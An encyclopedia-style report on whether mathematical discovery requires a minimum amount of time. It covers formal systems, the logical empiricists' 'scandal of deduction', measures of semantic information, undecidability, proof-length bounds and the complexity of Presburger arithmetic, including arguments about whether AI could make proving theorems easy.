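# Whether mathematical discovery needs a minimum amount of time

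## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

Whether mathematical discovery needs a minimum amount of time is a question in the philosophy of mathematics that draws on logic and the theory of computation. Mathematicians start with axioms, statements that their proofs may assume, and work out what follows from them, which can take centuries. The question is whether a reasoner far faster and more capable than any human would still need some of that time, and if so, why.

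A delay of this kind is unsurprising in the natural sciences. A physicist with two theories that fit every measurement so far has to wait for a new measurement, and perhaps for someone to build the instrument. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this point in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what powerful AI could achieve. He writes that new data may require tools such as a bigger particle accelerator, and that particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, so greater intelligence might not help them much. When each experiment has to build on the last, a project may even have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

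A mathematician working from fixed axioms does not have to wait for a new instrument. In *Mathematical Problems*, his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, David Hilbert (1900) required that any solution be established in a finite number of steps from a finite number of hypotheses, all contained in the statement of the problem. He was convinced that every definite problem has either an answer or a proof that no solution is possible, though he admitted that no one had proved this. He told his audience, "You can find it by pure reason." He also contrasted two famous problems. The three-body problem, which asks how three masses move under one another's gravity, arose from the needs of astronomy, while Fermat's problem was a free invention of pure reason. Fermat's problem asks for a proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2.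 Astronomical observation could not have helped with this, yet more than 350 years passed between Fermat's claim and Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s.

Ordinary research is quicker but still slow. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, notes in remarks reprinted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025) that contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. A physicist spends those years waiting for a fact she can't deduce from what she has, but a mathematician already has everything the theorem follows from, so it is not obvious why the work takes years.

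### A formal system small enough to see whole

Logicians make "everything that the theorem follows from" exact by using a formal system, which consists of a fixed language, a list of axioms, and mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. Rules are mechanical if an algorithm, a procedure explicit enough for a machine to carry out without judgement, can apply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that an algorithm must be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly.

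A toy example has four symbols: I, +, = and ≠. A statement consists of a block of strokes, a plus sign, a second block, one of the two signs = and ≠, and a last block. There is one axiom, I+I=II. There are two rules. The first allows anyone who has a line to add a stroke to its first block and a stroke to its last. The second does the same for the second block and the last. Here is a proof that two and two make four:

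1. I+I=II (the axiom)
2. II+I=III (from line 1, by the first rule)
3. II+II=IIII (from line 2, by the second rule)

A proof is a finite list of lines like this one, in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A theorem is a statement that has a proof. Proof length is the number of symbols a proof contains, here 6 + 8 + 10 = 24 if line breaks do not count. No shorter proof of this theorem exists because the axiom has two strokes to the left of its equals sign, the theorem has four, and each use of a rule adds only one.

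Refuting a statement in this system means proving the same statement with the opposite sign. I+I=III has no proof, because the rules keep the same number of strokes on both sides. I+I≠III has no proof either, because no rule ever introduces the sign ≠. I+I=III is therefore an independent statement, one that the system can neither prove nor refute, although anyone who reads the symbols as intended can see that it is false. We can close this gap by adding as axioms all the ≠ statements whose sides have different numbers of strokes. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that this approach cannot close every gap in a consistent formal system (one that never proves both a statement and its denial) that contains a certain amount of arithmetic. Such a system has independent statements, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, adding axioms always leaves others, so long as the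 result is still a formal system.

The last term is "computable function", which means a function whose values some algorithm can work out in finite time. Examples include the function that doubles a number and the function that takes any string of symbols and returns 1 if the string is a proof in the toy system and 0 otherwise.

Working mathematicians skip steps, draw diagrams and appeal to what their readers know, so they do not write proofs of this sort. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, assume that one could in principle rewrite such arguments as formal proofs from accepted axioms, such as those of the set theory ZFC, which are more than enough for ordinary mathematics. They concede that the rewriting can be arduous, but reply that finding the informal argument usually takes far more work than filling in its details, so treating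 proofs as formal does not badly distort where the difficulty lies. That seems right as a rule, though it is a judgement from experience.

### What it means for a theorem to exist already

The claim that all the theorems "already exist" once someone has chosen the axioms can mean that the theorems follow from the axioms, that their proofs exist as possible strings of symbols, or that the theorems are true whether or not anyone proves them. Two of these three meanings do not distinguish mathematics from physics.

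Many mathematicians, like Gödel, are Platonists who hold that mathematical statements describe a realm independent of human beings. On this view, a statement can be true without following from a given set of axioms. Dean and Naibo give the standard example: most logicians believe that ZFC is consistent, but ZFC itself cannot prove it. Physical facts are also independent of us. For example, a particle had its mass before physicists could measure it. If mathematical truths are independent in the same way, a long wait to discover them is no more puzzling than a long wait to measure the mass.

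Existing as a possible string is an even weaker form of existence. The proof that two and two make four is an arrangement of a few symbols, so in that sense it was available before anyone wrote it down. So were every false proof and the table of results from an experiment that nobody has run yet, since the table is an arrangement of digits. A physicist gains nothing from knowing that the right table is among the possible tables.

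A mathematical result follows from axioms and rules the mathematician already has, whereas the result of an experiment does not follow from anything the physicist knows. For example, II+II=IIII follows from one axiom and two rules that fit on a postcard. The puzzle depends on this difference and does not require Platonism. The Encyclopedia.com article *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes a formalist attitude that spread after the rise of non-Euclidean geometry. On this view, mathematicians only work out the consequences of axioms and take no professional interest in what the axioms are true of. A formalist of that kind can be just as puzzled that working out the consequences takes so long.

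In the cases that matter most here, a statement follows from the axioms exactly when it has a proof. A statement follows if it holds under every interpretation that makes the axioms true, a definition that doesn't mention proofs. By Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", every statement that follows in this sense also has a finite proof. This was the main theorem of his 1929 dissertation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kurt Gödel*). A particular set of axioms can still be incomplete, because an independent statement holds under some interpretations of those axioms and fails under others. But anything that does follow from the axioms has a proof that is a finite string, which somebody could in principle look for.

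### Finding every theorem by listing strings

Checking a proof takes no insight. In the toy system, one compares each line with the axiom and the lines above it. In a realistic formal system, the comparison is longer but of the same kind.

A simple machine can therefore discover every theorem without data or mathematical insight. It writes out all strings of one symbol, then all strings of two symbols, and so on, and checks whether each string is a proof. When a string is a proof, the machine prints the proof's last line. Every proof has finite length, so the machine reaches each one after a finite number of strings.

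Besides being slow, the machine searches forever if a statement has no proof, and we can't tell from the search so far whether a proof will turn up later. This does no harm in a consistent system with no independent statements, such as one for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, because the search eventually finds a proof of either the statement or its negation. In richer systems, it may never find either. Suber's *Gödel's Proof*, a set of teaching notes, warns students not to confuse a test for being a proof, which such systems have, with a test for being a theorem, which they usually lack.

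Checking every string would also take too long. If the language has 50 symbols, there are 50¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, or about 10¹⁷⁰. A machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need roughly 10¹⁴⁴ years, and the universe is a little over 10¹⁰ years old. Each symbol added to the length of the string multiplies the number of possible strings by 50.

100 symbols is short for a proof, and almost nothing that a mathematician would call a theorem can be proved in so few. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) uses a standard system for propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by words such as "if" and "not". The system has three axiom schemes (patterns that can be filled in with any statements) and a single rule: from X and "if X then Y", derive Y. The paper's example proof shows that any statement A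 implies itself. It uses three instances of the axioms and applies the rule twice, and its five lines come to 67 symbols when written out in full.

Listing strings is an inefficient way to search for a proof, because nearly all strings are gibberish. In the toy system, if we count the line break as a fifth symbol, the proof that two and two make four is one of about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ strings of its length. A searcher who starts from the axiom and applies rules only to the latest line has two choices at each of two steps, so there are only four derivations to check. Taking only legal steps greatly shortens the search for short proofs, but the number of derivations can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. With ten legal choices at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to take a hundred steps.

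Ota and colleagues built a program that searches in the more sensible way, and their experiment closely reproduces the puzzle in a machine. The program started with only the axioms and the rule, and had no theorems, human proofs or mathematical text to learn from. At first it combined axioms at random. Whenever it reached a theorem, it used the steps that had led there to train a neural network that chose later steps. At the end of each round, it picked out general theorems that it had trouble proving again, and from then on it could use them as lemmas. Ota and colleagues report that the program proved tens of thousands of theorems, including benchmark problems written by people, and that the total grew from round to round. All these theorems followed from what the program had at the start, but it still had to search for them, and the later rounds built on the earlier ones. The experiment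 shows that the wait is not limited to human mathematicians, but it does not show how long other theorems must take, because propositional logic is an unusually well-behaved part of mathematics.

### Three kinds of minimum

"Minimum time" is also ambiguous. It may mean the least number of steps that one particular theorem requires. For II+II=IIII, the minimum is three lines and 24 symbols, because any written proof must be at least that long. If no proof were required, a program that prints "theorem" would be right by luck about every theorem after a single step.

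Luck no longer matters when one algorithm has to answer a whole class of questions, and one can then ask for the least number of steps that any such algorithm needs. Dean and Naibo treat the discovery of proofs this way, as the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary sentence of the language is derivable from fixed axioms. Results about classes usually describe the hardest question of a given size, and a class can contain many easy questions even when its hardest ones are very hard. Dean and Naibo give the example of prime numbers. Numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 have long had their own test for being prime, the Lucas–Lehmer test, which is easier than testing numbers in general. The questions that mathematicians choose to ask might likewise be easier than the average question in their language, or harder. Dean and Naibo raise this as a serious objection to their own approach.

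Both of these quantities count steps. The total number of steps is the work, and the time taken to carry them out is the elapsed time. Elapsed time depends on how many steps can go on at once and on the speed of each step, which physics limits. A million machines that share out the 10¹⁷⁰ strings do the same work as one machine in a millionth of the elapsed time. Checking a finished proof divides up just as well, because a different person can compare each line with the lines above it. Constructing a proof may not divide up as well, because nobody can apply a rule to line 2 of the toy proof until line 2 exists. In this respect a chain of deductions resembles a chain of experiments.

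A claim about one of these minimums therefore implies little about the others. A theorem may have a short proof that is very hard to find, and an enormous amount of work may take only an afternoon if it is divided among enough machines.

There are four main views about where the delay comes from. One is that a proof adds nothing to what the axioms already contain, so a perfect reasoner would see every theorem at once and the delay comes only from human weakness. Others hold that deduction is work that no reasoner can skip. They cite, among other results, the undecidable problems, which are classes of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. One can also reject the contrast with physics and say that mathematics does have inputs, which arrive over time much as data do. Still others accept that the limits on deduction are real but think they reveal little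 about intelligence.

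## The view that proofs add nothing, so delay is only human weakness

The logical empiricists, a group of philosophers and scientists centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, held that all knowledge of the world comes from observation. Mathematics was awkward for them because mathematicians seem to reach certainty just by thinking. They answered that a theorem only spells out what people committed themselves to when they accepted the axioms, so it is not knowledge of the world. On this view, a mind without limits would have no use for proofs.

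Hans Hahn, a mathematician in the group, made this case in two lectures in 1932. His example, in *Logique, mathématiques et connaissance de la réalité* (1935), is a Mr Dupont with a flower in his buttonhole. Suppose someone asserts that the flower is a rose or a carnation, that if it is a carnation it is white, and that it is not white. She has then also asserted that it is a rose, perhaps without noticing, and deduction makes her aware of it. She can't learn by deduction whether the flower really is a rose. If she looks and finds that it isn't, she has to withdraw one of her three assertions.

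Hahn expected his audience to doubt that all of mathematics, with its hard-won and surprising results, could consist of tautologies, statements that are true whatever the facts are. He replied that we are not omniscient. An omniscient mind would instantly know everything that a group of statements asserts. It would know at once that 24 × 31 is 744 (the French text has 21 × 31, evidently a slip) and would need neither logic nor mathematics. We have to work through a series of transformations, which is why the result can surprise us.

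A. J. Ayer brought the doctrine to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). The book made him the movement's leading English representative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*. Ayer thought that a being with an infinitely powerful intellect would find logic and mathematics uninteresting, because it would see at once everything its definitions implied.

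*The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes the philosopher Carl Hempel, who took the same view in 1945. Hempel held that all deduction is like deducing "This figure is a triangle" from "This figure is a right triangle", which repeats part of what we started with. On his view, Pythagoras' theorem asserts nothing "objectively or theoretically new" compared with the postulates of geometry, although it may be psychologically new to someone who had not realised that it followed from them. But his triangle example is very easy, whereas nobody sees Pythagoras' theorem in Euclid's postulates just by reading them.

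### A measure on which every theorem scores zero

Duncombe points out in *The Scandal of Deduction and Aristotle's Method for Discovering Syllogisms* that "contained in the premises" is a metaphor. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) gave it an exact meaning in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. They started from the idea that a statement is informative to the extent that it rules out possibilities.

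Their running example is a census of three people, a, b and c, which records whether each is male or female and young or old. That makes six yes-or-no facts and 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes. The statement "a is male and young, and b is female and young" leaves c's sex and age open, so it holds in 4 of the 64 outcomes and rules out 60.

To get from possibilities to amounts, one gives every outcome a probability. The probability p of a statement is then the total for the outcomes in which it holds. Carnap and Bar-Hillel use two measures. One is simply 1 − p. The other, which D'Agostino and Floridi express in bits, is

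information = −log₂ p.

If all 64 outcomes are equally likely, the statement about a and b has p = 4/64 = 1/16 and carries 4 bits, one for each of the four facts it settles. The statement "a is male or a is not male" holds in all 64 outcomes, so p = 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, it carries no information, and neither does any other logical truth.

Deduction also adds no information by this measure. In the example of Mr Dupont's flower, "it is a rose", "it is a carnation" and "it is white" can be treated as three separate yes-or-no matters, with eight equally likely combinations. Only one combination fits all three premises, namely that the flower is a rose, not a carnation and not white. The premises together therefore have probability 1/8 and carry 3 bits. Adding the conclusion "it is a rose" leaves the same combination, so the total is still 3 bits.

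Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that, by their measure, "17 × 19 = 323" carries zero information, and that the theorem that a triangle's three medians meet in a point carries none relative to the axioms of Euclidean geometry. Neither statement can be expressed in the very simple languages for which they worked out the theory, so they were predicting how it would extend to richer ones. They also say that there is another good sense of "information" in which such statements carry some, and for some people perhaps a lot. They explain informally that their own measure suits an "ideal" receiver, which has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and knows every consequence of whatever else it knows.

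### Why Hintikka called this a scandal

The philosopher C. D. Broad called the unsolved problems of induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, a scandal of philosophy. In 1970 the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka wrote that deduction had its own scandal. He said that any clever freshman who hears that logical truths have no empirical content will ask in what other sense deduction gives us new information. Hintikka thought there must be such a sense, because otherwise logic and mathematics would have no point.

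Hempel had already answered that the novelty is psychological. Hintikka, quoted by Duncombe, thought this turned deduction into "some sort of intellectual psycho-analysis". If the only novelty is psychological, whether a theorem is new depends on what a particular person has noticed, and no theorem is new to mathematics as a discipline. The philosopher Michael Dummett objected that if accepting the axioms amounted to knowing the theorems, mathematics would be "merely a matter of getting things down on paper".

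As Duncombe sets out the scandal, a valid deductive argument never has a new conclusion, and an argument without a new conclusion is not useful, so no valid argument is useful. Hempel and Hintikka both respond by looking for a sense in which the conclusion is new. Duncombe argues that Aristotle would instead have denied that a useful argument needs a new conclusion. Aristotle's *Prior Analytics* gives a method that starts from the conclusion and works back to premises. To prove that every biologist is a scholar, one lists the terms that apply to every biologist and the terms that apply only to scholars, then looks for a term on both lists, such as "scientist".

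Mathematicians often know the conclusion they want and have to find an argument for it, as in Aristotle's method. Everyone who worked on Fermat's problem knew the statement they hoped to prove, but finding the argument took a long time. So even if Hempel is right that the conclusion is nothing new, that doesn't explain the delay. Aristotle does say that the more terms one has on the lists, the faster one reaches a conclusion.

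### Reasoners who know everything that follows

The ideal receiver also turns up in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with statements about knowledge. Hintikka's standard account starts with a set of possible worlds, complete ways that things might be. Some of these are compatible with what a person knows, and learning something narrows them down. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain stops considering the worlds in which it is dry. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, states the rule:

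a person knows that φ exactly when φ is true in every world compatible with what she knows.

This makes everyone logically omniscient, which means that they know everything that follows from what they know. Suppose that she knows φ and that ψ follows from φ. By the rule, φ is true in all the worlds she hasn't ruled out. ψ is true in every world where φ is true, so it is also true in all the worlds she hasn't ruled out, and by the rule she knows ψ. She also knows every tautology, however long, because tautologies are true in every possible world.

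This rule is badly wrong as a description of real reasoners. It implies that a student who knows the axioms of set theory also knows Fermat's Last Theorem and every theorem that nobody has proved yet. Jago notes that the rule takes no account of a reasoner's abilities, memory or time, the last of which is the subject of this report.

Hintikka tried two solutions, and Jago argues that neither works. The first kept the rule but reinterpreted it. A person may fail to know a consequence of what she knows, but she could not defend denying it once someone had shown her an argument she would accept. Jago answers that some statements are too long for any physical reasoner to take in, so no argument about them would persuade her. If we require only that a proof exist, whether or not she would accept it, then "indefensible" just means "there is a proof", which gives no reason to say that she knows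 the conclusion.

In 1975 Hintikka gave up the assumption that whatever seems possible to a reasoner is logically possible. People who have not worked out everything that follows from what they know may regard a situation as possible even though it contains a hidden contradiction. Someone who hasn't done the multiplication, for example, can think it possible that 24 × 31 is 734. This approach is much closer to how people reason, and it allows doubt about statements that are logical truths. Logical induction, a method of giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, must allow the same doubt. The approach requires some account of how well hidden a contradiction can be.

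### Hintikka's repair: how many individuals at once

Hintikka measured this by counting the individuals that a reasoner has to consider together. Each "every" or "some" inside the scope of another adds one to the count. For example, if one person is older than a second, and the second is older than a third, then the first is older than the third. Understanding this rule requires thinking about three people at a time.

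Now suppose that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, and Cal is older than Dee. It follows that Ann is older than Dee. The rule mentions only three people, so a proof of the general statement about such chains has to bring in a fourth. It applies the rule first to Ann, Ben and Cal, to show that Ann is older than Cal, and then to Ann, Cal and Dee.

Hintikka pictured a world as an urn from which one draws individuals, and he allowed urns whose contents change between draws. In one such urn, Dee can never be the third person drawn but can be the fourth. Every three-draw test of the rule succeeds, because Ann, Cal and Dee, the trio that would expose the failure, never come up in that order. A fourth draw can show that Ann is not older than Dee. No real world behaves like this, but a person who makes only three draws can't distinguish this urn from one whose contents stay the same, so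 she may treat an impossible world as possible.

This gives two quantities where Carnap and Bar-Hillel had one. Depth information rules out every possibility that contains a contradiction, however well hidden the contradiction is. It coincides with Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, and by that measure the statement about four people adds nothing to the rule about three. Surface information rules out a contradictory possibility only once the contradiction shows at the number of individuals under consideration. It grows when a proof brings in a new individual, as the proof about Ann and Dee does.

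Hintikka also wanted surface information because, unlike depth information, it is computable. Computing depth information would require an algorithm that can tell whether any given statement in first-order logic is a logical truth, and no such algorithm exists. He called measures that nobody can effectively calculate "well-nigh absurd", since the purpose of measuring information is to let us review what we know.

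His repair has a serious gap, which Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson pressed in 2008 and D'Agostino and Floridi also discuss. It works only for some deductions about relations between individuals, such as "older than". It doesn't work for deductions that use only properties, such as "young" or "white", or for propositional logic, where the steps depend on words like "or" and "if". The deduction about Mr Dupont's rose therefore still scores zero. Hintikka accepted this for propositional logic, whose inferences he regarded as trivial because a mechanical test for its tautologies exists. But a mechanical test may take a very long time to run.

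### D'Agostino and Floridi's repair: how many nested assumptions

The mechanical test for a tautology is a truth table, with one row for every combination of true and false. Ludwig Wittgenstein had claimed that in a suitable notation we could recognise logical truths by inspection, and a truth table provides such a notation. Mr Dupont's flower needs 8 rows. Every further basic statement doubles the number, so an argument with 300 of them needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. D'Agostino and Floridi cite a 1971 theorem of Stephen Cook, by which a feasible algorithm for recognising tautologies would also give feasible algorithms for a large class of other hard problems. An algorithm is feasible in this sense if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Most researchers conjecture that no feasible algorithm for recognising tautologies exists. If so, D'Agostino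 and Floridi argue, it is odd to call a conclusion "contained" in the premises when no feasible procedure could extract it.

They grade inferences by how much a reasoner has to suppose along the way. The inference to Mr Dupont's rose requires no supposing, because each step uses only information the reasoner already has. The flower is not white, and if it were a carnation it would be white, so it is not a carnation. It is a rose or a carnation, so it is a rose.

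In a slightly different example, the flower is a rose or a carnation, if it is a rose it is scented, and if it is a carnation it is scented. It follows that the flower is scented, but none of the simple steps applies, because we don't know which flower it is. We have to suppose that it is a rose and conclude that it is scented, then suppose that it is not a rose, and therefore a carnation, and again conclude that it is scented. Since both suppositions lead to the same conclusion, we can drop them and keep the conclusion. Until then, the suppositions are information that the premises do not contain. D'Agostino and Floridi call this "virtual information", and they attribute the informativeness of propositional logic to the use of such information.

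An inference has grade 0 if it needs no suppositions and grade 1 if it needs suppositions but never one inside another. At grade 2 the reasoner may make a second supposition while the first is still in force, and each higher grade allows one more level of nesting. (D'Agostino and Floridi call the grade "depth", but it differs from both Hintikka's depth information and logical depth.) Each grade allows inferences that the one below does not, and unlimited nesting gives ordinary propositional logic.

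They also state that, for premises and a conclusion of total length n, an algorithm can settle whether the conclusion follows at grade k in a number of steps of order n²ᵏ⁺², though they leave the proof of this general bound to a later paper. The bound is of order n² at grade 0, n⁴ at grade 1 and n⁶ at grade 2. For n = 1,000 and a machine that takes a billion steps a second, ignoring constant factors, this comes to a thousandth of a second at grade 0, about 17 minutes at grade 1 and about 32 years at grade 2. The problem counts as feasible for any fixed grade, but their bound for the whole of propositional logic is exponential.

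This repair covers only propositional logic, which Hintikka's misses, so neither repair covers deductions with "all" and "some" that use only properties. This repair also explains why Hempel's right triangle is a misleading example. If the premise is read as "this figure is a triangle and has a right angle", the inference has grade 0. The repair also ties how informative an inference is to the work of checking it, which neither Hempel nor Carnap and Bar-Hillel tried to do.

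### Needing no data and needing no time

The logical empiricists were right that a proof needs no data from observation. If a statement follows from the axioms, it holds whenever the axioms hold, and no observation could add to the grounds for it. Measuring flowers or triangles would not have helped anyone prove Pythagoras' theorem. None of the repairs to their view changes this.

Their argument about time was much weaker. Every theorem scores exactly 0 bits on Carnap and Bar-Hillel's scale, so the score can't predict how long any of them will take to prove. "Two and two make four" took two applications of a rule in the toy system with strokes, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem took centuries. Logical depth, the running time of the nearly shortest programs that produce an object, is one attempt to measure what this score leaves out.

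The argument assumes the unlimited mind's speed rather than establishing it. Hahn's omniscient mind knows everything instantly by definition. Carnap and Bar-Hillel openly define their ideal receiver as drawing consequences "instantaneously", and they compare it to the ideal gas of physics, which is useful even though no actual gas is ideal. But a real gas behaves more and more like an ideal gas as it gets thinner, whereas making a computer faster does not turn it into an ideal receiver. The ideal receiver knows every consequence of the axioms, so it could tell whether any given statement follows from them. In first-order logic, no algorithm can do that for all statements and axioms, however fast the machine.

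The weakness is not particularly human either, since the theorem-discovery program of Ota and colleagues also had to search. A defender of Hahn could reasonably reply that "human" was only a manner of speaking and that the delay comes from being finite. But this reply gives up most of what made the view interesting. If every finite reasoner has to wait, then even one far more capable than any human may have to wait, and only an infinite mind, which nobody could build, would avoid the delay.

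None of this proves that any particular theorem needs a long time. Hintikka counted individuals, not steps. D'Agostino and Floridi's bounds are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might be quicker, and their case that propositional logic is hard in general rests on a conjecture. A fast test for tautologies would refute that conjecture and make it much quicker to check whether a conclusion follows in propositional logic, but every theorem would still carry zero bits.

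## The view that deduction is work no reasoner can skip

The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo think that proofs take time because finding them is work. In a 2024 paper, they argue that settling open questions will stay difficult for computers for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people, which is that the task is inherently hard for any computing system. If they are right, a mind far more capable than ours would still have to do the work, though perhaps faster.

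### The argument and its premises

Dean and Naibo argue from three premises that artificial intelligence will not make finding proofs substantially less difficult. The first is that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and that we can measure its difficulty by studying a single problem, the theoremhood problem, which is to decide, for any given statement in the language of a formal system, whether it is a theorem. The second is that, for a wide range of the formal systems that matter to mathematicians, this problem ranks very high on the scales that logicians and computer scientists use for difficulty. The third is that nobody can build and use hardware that decides arbitrary cases of a problem ranked that high.

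Computers can still find proofs, and the listing machine would eventually find all of them. But Dean and Naibo claim that no advance in computing will make settling open questions a routine calculation.

The second premise rests on proved theorems, and the third depends partly on physics. The weakest point is the first premise's claim that the theoremhood problem measures the difficulty mathematicians face. Dean and Naibo say in the paper that it does so "accurately", but in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, a later post for a blog read by mathematicians, they say only that it approximates the difficulty.

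Dean and Naibo argue that their conclusion is easier to reach if mathematicians want to know what is true, rather than what is provable from some list of axioms. For arithmetic, deciding which statements are true is much harder, on the standard ranking of undecidable problems, than deciding which are provable. Anyone who objects that provability is a poor substitute for truth should therefore expect mathematicians' task to be even harder than the argument claims.

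### No algorithm recognises all the theorems

Logicians worried about the theoremhood problem before electronic computers existed. In a 1921 lecture that Dean and Naibo quote, Heinrich Behmann compared the search for a general procedure for proving mathematical propositions to the medieval search for the philosopher's stone, and said that success would turn all of mathematics into "one enormous triviality". In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote that the main problem of mathematical logic was whether such a procedure exists. G. H. Hardy thought it very fortunate that nobody had one, because if there were a mechanical set of rules for solving every problem, "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end".

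Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists. The easiest way to prove their result uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Suppose that an algorithm H always decided this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such algorithm exists.

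Some formal systems have enough arithmetic to describe a program's run step by step, and never prove that a program stops when it doesn't. In such a system, if a program stops, a complete record of its run can be turned into a proof of the statement "this program stops". If the program never stops, the system has no proof of that statement. The statement is therefore a theorem exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could tell the system's theorems from other statements would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

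Dean and Naibo stress that this depends little on the choice of axioms or computer. It holds for ZFC, for much weaker systems and for nearly all the alternatives that logicians have proposed. It also holds for every kind of computer that meets some general conditions first formulated by Robin Gandy, roughly that the machine has limited complexity and that each part responds only to its surroundings. Today's computers meet these conditions whatever their speed or software.

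Dean and Naibo also explain why success at board games or protein folding is a poor guide here. An algorithm that decides whether any given statement is a theorem would solve the halting problem and, among others, Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm solves either of these in general. Dean and Naibo presume that a program that plays chess perfectly would have no similar consequences.

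### No formula limits the length of proofs

The result of Church and Turing has a consequence for how long a reasoner can need to prove a theorem, though the result itself is not about time.

Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, derive it in a few lines. Suppose that some computable function f set a limit on proofs, so that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of fewer than f(n) symbols. We could then test any statement of n symbols in three steps:

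1. Work out f(n).
2. Write out all the strings of fewer than f(n) symbols. There are finitely many.
3. Check whether any of them is a proof of the statement. If one is, the statement is a theorem. If none is, it is not a theorem, because a theorem would have had a proof among them.

This procedure would always finish with the right answer, so it would decide theoremhood, which is impossible. Hence there is no such f. Even if f(n) is a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the ten below it, some theorem has no proof shorter than f(n), where n is the number of symbols in the theorem. Infinitely many theorems must have no proof within the limit, because if there were only finitely many, we could give the procedure a list of them and it would still decide theoremhood.

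A reasoner who has to write out a proof needs at least one step per symbol, so she needs at least f(n) steps for these theorems. No computable function limits the time needed by a reasoner who recognises theorems without writing out proofs either, provided that some algorithm could imitate her. Suppose that she eventually recognises every theorem and never mistakes anything else for one. If a computable function g limited her time, we could show her a statement of n symbols, wait for g(n) steps and treat silence as a no. Imitating her would then give us an algorithm for deciding whether any statement is a theorem, which is again impossible.

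There is a limit to how long the shortest proof of a theorem of a given length can be. For example, there are only finitely many theorems of 100 symbols, so one of their shortest proofs is the longest. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) bounds this length using the busy beaver function BB(m), which gives the largest output of any program of size m that eventually stops. A program that contains a statement of size n and searches through all possible proofs in order of length has size n + k, where k is a constant for the search instructions (Lacerda leaves out a small correction). If the statement is a theorem, the program stops and prints the shortest proof, which therefore can't be longer than BB(n + k). If there is no proof up to that length, the statement has no proof at all.

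This bound has no practical use because BB is not computable. If it were, we could use it as f in the procedure above. Lacerda also recounts an older argument by Gregory Chaitin that gives a similar bound for counterexamples. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, its smallest counterexample is below a particular busy beaver number, so checking finitely many numbers would in principle settle the conjecture, though no general method can calculate how many.

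### When an algorithm exists but takes too long

Calude and Staiger point out that their theorem applies to ZFC and to the elementary theory of groups, but not to elementary Euclidean geometry or to arithmetic with addition and no multiplication, because algorithms can decide every statement in those two theories. Arithmetic with addition only is called Presburger arithmetic, after Mojżesz Presburger, who found such an algorithm around 1930. Its language can express, for example, that every number is either twice some number or one more than twice some number, but not Goldbach's conjecture, because defining "prime" requires multiplication.

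Programmers began putting Presburger's method on computers in the 1950s and found that it was too slow even for very simple statements. Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that no better method could cure this. There is a constant c greater than zero such that, for every algorithm that decides Presburger arithmetic and every sufficiently large n, some statement of n symbols takes the algorithm more than

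2^(2^(cn))

steps. To see how fast this grows, suppose purely for illustration that c is 0.1 and that n = 100 already counts as sufficiently large. Then cn = 10, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the bound is 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ steps. A machine that takes a billion billion steps a second would need about 6 × 10²⁸² years. The figure depends heavily on c. If c were 0.01, the bound at 100 symbols would be 4 steps, and it would not reach 2¹⁰²⁴ until the statement had 1,000 symbols. The theorem settles how the difficulty grows, but it doesn't tell us how hard any particular short statement is.

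Fischer and Rabin's bounds hold for nondeterministic procedures as well as ordinary computers. Such procedures may guess at any step and succeed if some sequence of guesses works, so even perfect luck in choosing what to try next would not avoid the bounds. The same bounds apply to the length of the shortest proofs, for every complete list of axioms that are easy to recognise. Choosing cleverer axioms for Presburger arithmetic therefore can't make all its proofs reasonably short.

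In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that hopes for automated theorem proving had been disappointed, because the number of combinations to search grew so quickly that it cancelled out every increase in computer power. Michael Rabin suggested the next year that the problem itself was at fault, rather than the programs. In *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence* (1974), an address to a computing congress in Stockholm, he said that for rather short sentences the shortest proof or calculation would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be impractically long. Dean and Naibo present their argument as an updated version of Lighthill's and Rabin's.

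Rabin was guessing when he said "almost always". His theorem with Fischer guarantees one hard statement for each algorithm and each large length, but most statements could still be easy. He said explicitly that the results only "point to the possibility" that theorem provers must behave badly.

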